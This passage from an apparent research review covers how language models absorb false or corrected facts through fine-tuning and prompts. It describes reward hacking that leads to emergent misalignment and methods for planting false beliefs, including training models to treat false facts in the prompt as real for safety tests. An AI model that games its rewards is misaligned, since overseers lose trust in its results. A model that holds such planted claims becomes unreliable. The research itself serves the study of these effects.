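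Telling the model to pretend the false world was real did prevent belief when the researchers put that instruction, with a description of the world, in the system prompt of the training conversations. After they removed the prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. In ordinary documents, the same approach weakened belief but didn't always prevent it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model stored the lesson as part of a role, without changing its usual beliefs.

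A simpler explanation is that training had little error to correct, because the system prompt already contained the false claims and an untrained model gives the matching answers when told to pretend. Training would therefore have changed the weights less. Simple warnings in conversations reduced belief only in egregious claims, so the conversational format wasn't enough by itself. But the study didn't test conversations that supplied the full false context without the instruction to pretend.

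The kind of denial may matter too. In an informal LessWrong follow-up to a paper on "negation neglect", gabeorosan fine-tuned models on false documents with different introductions. A plain statement that the document was false had little effect. Belief was significantly weaker when the introduction attributed the text to a known fiction author or had a credible expert deny the claim, though the introductions were all about the same length. These framings more closely resemble text in pretraining data. The finding that credible institutions made little difference is compatible with this result, because those institutions supported the claim instead of denying it.

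These results suggest that, for corrections, documents that focus on the new fact are safer than documents that repeat the old one to deny it, though none of the experiments compared the two directly.

### When later training depends on the belief

Another way to test a belief is to see whether it affects what the model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) did this with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Learning to reward hack can cause emergent misalignment, as training on insecure code did in GPT-4o. Using a training prompt that presents reward hacking as acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny tested whether training the model on documents beforehand could provide the same protection.

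Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. This was ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues had used per claim. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking more favourably when asked about it directly, in related tasks and in adversarial debates. It also judged its own reward-hacking outputs more favourably.

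They then used reinforcement learning to teach this model and the original one to reward hack, with several runs of each. The combined misalignment score, an average of ten measures, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the runs without them. A permutation test gave p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with so few runs. The protective prompt, by contrast, kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to reward hack.

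Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, because training on the documents alone raised one of the ten measures. The gap remained when that measure was left out (p = 0.016). Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the association between reward hacking and misalignment that they were supposed to break. This would fit the weak effect of warnings, since a text that denies a connection between two things still mentions them together.

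A second experiment tested whether training could add an association instead. About 19,000 documents (59 million tokens) described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Training on these documents alone, or on reward hacking alone, had little effect on how often the model cited consequences when answering moral questions, but combining the two raised the rate substantially. So a smaller set of documents could influence later learning when there was no existing association to overcome.

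But the two experiments differ in other ways. One was meant to stop a trait from spreading, and the other to make one spread. The first set of documents also contained a new association, between reward hacking and helpfulness, so it didn't only try to override an old one. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that they haven't identified which difference matters, and they tested only one model in one training environment. Their claim concerned whether a behaviour is acceptable, so the result applies to corrections of plain facts only by analogy.

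New associations can be fragile too. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a fictional trading world whose dispatchers follow a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In later decisions where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the training decisions favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

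In conversation, both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally, so a model's statements can differ from its choices even when the association is new. But the 164 decisions were direct examples of the behaviour the researchers later tested, while much of the earlier text only described it. The comparison therefore shows how easily later examples can override a learned motive, but doesn't measure how readily a model forgets an isolated fact.

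### Are corrections harder than additions?

Training a model on corrections can also damage its unrelated knowledge. In *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025), researchers taught GPT-2 models 2,000 facts, then 1,000 more, then 1,000 updates that contradicted the second set. The updates destroyed much of the models' knowledge of the first 2,000 facts, which were unrelated. GPT-2 XL lost this knowledge even when it failed to learn the updates, and restricting the changes to little-used neurons didn't prevent the loss.

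Adding new facts can do similar damage. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly made a model less accurate about those it already knew, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing in old facts helped only partly. The two studies used different data and measures, so they don't show which kind of change does more damage.

Models can also learn corrections more easily than entirely new facts. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) compared the two in models that process both images and text. The models generally learned the corrections more readily, probably because they already represented the people or things involved. When the models received the facts with the question instead of through training, they did better with the new facts. The training result fits the advantage that Ou and colleagues found for facts about celebrities.

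A fair comparison would keep the subject equally familiar and vary only whether the model has an old answer. The claims about recent events in *Believe It or Not* come close, since only those set before the end of the training data contradict something in it. Training on documents implanted both kinds successfully on most behavioural tests. The strict probe detected two of the five earlier events and none of the later ones. An old answer may leave a trace, but the comparison is confounded because many of the later claims were that a surprising event, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, had not happened, which the original model already found likely. Results differed more between two kinds of claim that both contradicted the training data. The model usually accepted a false account of a recent event, but it often stopped endorsing a false law of gravity when questioned. The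 amount of other knowledge supporting an old answer may therefore matter more than whether the model has one.

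## Are facts given in the prompt integrated differently?

A correction in the prompt, unlike one learned in training, changes the model's representations only while it processes that conversation. The weights stay the same, so the old answer is still available. If a prompt says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model can copy "Rome" from the prompt or recall "Paris" from its weights, and the two answers compete.

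### Familiar words in a new arrangement

A prompt can change how a model represents words it already knows well. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then moved at random between neighbouring words, listing each word as they reached it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B this list without describing the grid. To predict the next word, the model had to favour the current word's neighbours.

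As the list grew, the model's representations took on the shape of the grid. The researchers averaged each word's representation over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. In the later layers, neighbours on the grid were also neighbours on the plot. The same happened when the researchers arranged words in a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, presumably because both are fruits, but almost opposite each other in layer 26, as they were on the ring.

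To measure the change, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average representation of word *i*, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. The energy falls as the representations of neighbours move closer together. The total probability the model gave to permitted next words rose slowly at first and then much faster, and the energy reached its minimum shortly before the faster rise began. With larger grids, the model needed more text to reach this turning point. When *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) repeated the experiment on the four-by-four grid, the probability reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 words.

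The original meanings remained, and the prompt temporarily added a new arrangement beside them. Models already represent the days of the week as a ring in calendar order, so Park and colleagues wrote a prompt that linked the days in a different order. The calendar ring stayed in the two strongest directions of the representations, and a new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough text in the prompt, the model's predictions followed the new order even though the new ring was weaker.

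### Can the model use the new arrangement?

Predicting the next word in the list is a narrow test. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models (4 to 27 billion parameters) other tasks that depended on the same kind of arrangement. They call a representation inert if it is present but does not affect the model's answer.

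In the first test, the models either continued the list directly or received it in a user's message and replied with the next word. The second version added only a few formatting tokens between the list and the answer. The models reliably chose a permitted word when continuing the list but struggled when replying, although their representations matched the arrangement about equally well in both versions. Lengthening the list to 1,500 words didn't help.

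The second test followed the list with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. Their best scores on any grid were about 40%, on the four-by-four one. On that grid, a model could score 33% on a one-step rule by picking at random from the words it had seen next to the given word. Some models scored over 75% when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule. The representations of the words also matched the grid less closely in the rule examples than in the list.

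Lepori and colleagues gave the second test to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, which write out their reasoning. Some of these models did much better when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt described the grid explicitly. They also often recognized that a list came from a grid, though the scoring didn't check whether they placed the words correctly. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

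### Copying instead of mapping

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that the model can predict the next word by copying, without needing a map. An induction circuit can do this using two types of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each position. When a word comes up again, induction heads attend to the word that followed it earlier and make that following word more likely. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple", which is always a permitted move in a walk on the grid.

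To test this, the researchers switched off some of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 attention heads. The table shows the approximate probability the model then gave to permitted words.

| Heads switched off | Probability of a permitted word |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 32 random heads | 85% |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 60% |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 40% |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | Below 60% |
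| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 30% |

Without the induction heads, the grid was still visible in the representations even though predictions were much worse. Without the previous-token heads, the grid broke up. The researchers suggest that the grid is a by-product of these heads, which mix each word's representation with that of the word before it, always a neighbour. Over a long list, this gives roughly

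new vector for a word = its old vector + the average of its neighbours' old vectors

Applying this formula once to random vectors was enough to produce a grid. If all the vectors start out unrelated and equally long, two adjacent words in the middle of the grid, each with four neighbours, end up with a cosine similarity of 0.4. Two middle words that touch only diagonally end up at 0.1, and words in opposite corners stay at 0.

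Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it. If a model needs to see a word only once to predict it correctly, and each of *n* words is equally likely at every step, its expected accuracy after *l* steps is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ˡ

With 25 words, the formula gives 98% after 100 steps, and its curve doesn't have the slow and fast phases observed in Llama. But the formula assumes that copying works perfectly after one example. Attention heads that copy more reliably after several examples could produce a slower rise.

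They also shifted the current word's representation to another word's place on the grid, using only the two main directions. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift. This suggests the arrangement affects predictions. However, moving "apple" towards "sand" might also make the induction heads look up what followed "sand", so copying could also explain the result.

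Copying could also explain why the models in the study by Lepori and colleagues did badly when they had to reply. The last token before the answer was a formatting token instead of the current word, so a circuit that looks up what followed that token earlier in the prompt would find nothing useful. But the copying account is also incomplete, because previous-token heads work from the start of the list, while the grid becomes visible only after many words.

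### When copying and recall disagree

The model had not learned to strongly expect particular words after those on the grid, so copying had less to compete with than when a prompt corrects a fact. Attention heads that copy from the prompt and blocks that recall facts from the weights both add to the residual stream, so the final scores combine their contributions. For example, suppose recall scores "Paris" 3 points above "Rome", and copying adds 2 points to "Rome". If these are the only possible answers, "Paris" still has a probability of 73%. If copying adds 5 points instead, "Rome" has a probability of 88%.

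Copying from the prompt can compete with recalling a stored fact, but the experiments on induction circuits didn't measure how strong copying must be to override the stored fact. The balance probably varies between facts and models. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, a passage supporting the old answer reversed most AlphaEdit edits, so a newly edited fact can be easy to override with a prompt.

The two mechanisms also compete during training. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task* (2024) trained a small network made only of attention layers. An induction head emerged abruptly and then competed with learning in the weights. Which one develops depends partly on the data, such as whether the same items tend to appear close together. A model's tendency to rely on its prompt may therefore come partly from its training text.

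### The same facts, in the prompt or in training

Facts in a prompt are often easier to reason with than fine-tuned ones. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of facts or put the whole set in its prompt, then gave it multiple-choice questions.

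One test used the invented celebrities from the original work on the reversal curse. With the facts in the prompt, the model almost always chose the right name for a description from four options. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, it scored almost zero, while guessing would give 25%. It always chose names that it had learned to produce as answers in training, so its score reflects a bias towards those names as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

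The gap was smaller in a test with 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". It was larger for syllogisms. For example, if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuned models did better than chance, perhaps because some conclusions follow the same word patterns as the premises, but they did much worse than models given the premises in the prompt.

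In another test, Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the words with nonsense. Here the fine-tuned model could reverse some facts. The researchers suggest that related facts gave it another way to reach the answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings may connect eagles with birds even if it has only read "birds include eagles". Putting the facts in the prompt still worked moderately better overall, but it helped very little when the only fact the text gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

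A long prompt can also cause interference, which is partly why the researchers included only an eighth of the documents from their largest datasets in the prompt.

Their remedy is to have a model draw inferences from facts in its prompt and add those inferences to the fine-tuning data. In one version, the model rewords and reverses individual sentences. Another version puts the full training set in the prompt and asks the model to connect one document with the others. On the celebrity test, fine-tuning on the expanded data worked about as well as giving the model the facts in its prompt, and it worked better on many of the tests with nonsense categories. The method loosely resembles the replay of memories from the hippocampus to the neocortex, except that the model also works out new conclusions before training.

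However, the added text may state the answer to a test question outright, in which case the model only has to recall it.

### When updated facts don't help

Real questions may require a model to combine several new facts with what it already knows. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called TRACK, which has 500 questions on recent facts from Wikidata, 500 on programming and 500 on mathematics. The researchers first asked each model ten times about each fact needed for a question. If the right answer wasn't the most common response, they counted the fact as unknown and supplied it before asking the full question.

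The table gives the share of Wikidata questions for which the model reached the right answer and its reasoning included all the necessary facts.

| Model | No facts supplied | Facts in the prompt | Facts in the prompt, longer reasoning | Fine-tuned on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5% | 13.1% | Not tested | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.5% | 83.6% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3% | 77.7% | 73.6% | 10.4% |
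| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% | 70.8% | 79.6% (o4-mini) | Not tested |

For the Qwen models, putting facts in the prompt worked far better than fine-tuning on them. For Llama, neither helped much. Gains were also small in programming and mostly small in mathematics, where the models already knew more of the facts.

Feng and colleagues report that supplying correct facts can make reasoning worse than supplying none. The clear drops came with longer reasoning or with MeLLo, a method that splits a question into parts and retrieves a fact for each. When they simply added the facts to the prompt, every drop was within the margin of error. With MeLLo, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 85.0% to 65.3%. The facts themselves didn't cause this drop, since accuracy was 87.0% when the same facts were simply in the prompt.

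The effect of longer reasoning depends on the measure. When Qwen3-1.7B was given the facts and reasoned for longer, its share of correct answers in mathematics rose to 75.6%, compared with 58.6% without the facts, but its score on the strict measure fell from 48.3% to 7.1%. Its reasoning less often included every step on the researchers' list. The model may have skipped steps or solved the problems another way.

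There is stronger evidence that irrelevant facts in the prompt hurt performance. When the prompt contained the missing facts for 500 questions instead of one, Qwen3-1.7B's score on Wikidata questions fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, and Qwen3-8B's from 77.7% to 51.5%. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%, so not all models have this weakness.

Feng and colleagues also examined where the reasoning went wrong when they added the facts to the prompt. Depending on the subject, 7.9% to 14.6% of the necessary facts were the first that a model's reasoning left out, and another 7.6% to 32.2% were missing after an earlier omission. In programming, o4-mini's reasoning included every necessary fact for 77.0% of questions, but the model did so and also produced a working program for only 40.6%.

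TRACK doesn't isolate the effect of competition with old knowledge. Feng and colleagues treat every unknown fact as a conflict, but many of the Wikidata facts probably date from after the models' training, so a model may have had no earlier answer.

### False facts under pressure

Competition is easier to see when the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. Prompted claims are easier to overturn than claims learned from synthetic documents, so Sutradhar and Roger tried to make prompted facts equally firm. They trained a single model on documents about many false facts, and before each document they stated its fact in a marked field of the system prompt. They wanted the model to accept any fact in that field, including facts that weren't in the training data.

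In a test of Qwen3-8B on 80 such facts, the user asked whether the claim was accurate, then objected twice and said that authoritative sources contradicted it. The original model still asserted the claim at the end of 0.6% of conversations. This rose to 47% after the document training, and to 55% after reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. Models trained on documents about one specific fact kept asserting it even more often.

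A conversation counted toward the 0.6% figure only if the original model also asserted the claim at the start, so the figure doesn't show how often pressure changed the model's answer. The model may have rejected most of the claims immediately. In another test with 80 facts, the original model went along with the prompted fact in 30% of its responses, but did so without naming the prompt as the source in only 8%. A user who supplies a correction may well want the model to say where the correction came from. But Sutradhar and Roger wanted to remove such remarks because they hoped to use the method in safety tests that depend on a model believing that a false situation is real.

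Training on more facts made the method work better. On simple questions, the share of responses that used an unseen fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. But the share for the larger Qwen3.6-27B never exceeded 20%, although it followed the facts in about 90% of responses.

The Jacobian lens suggests that the original Qwen3-8B represents a false fact in the prompt as false before it starts to answer. At the end of the marked field, words such as "false" and "wrong" filled an average of 0.53 of the lens's top ten places for false facts, compared with 0.007 for true ones. In the model trained on many facts, the averages were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that a probe often classified false facts in the prompt as true. They used different models and more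 persuasive prompts, and the probe and the lens may also detect different things.

The training also made the models less likely to register false statements in the system prompt outside the marked field. When Sutradhar and Roger put false statements there, the lens reading was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The trained models were still better than models trained on a single fact at distinguishing real things from invented ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original model scored 0.94, the model trained on many prompted facts 0.84, and the single-fact models 0.62 on average.
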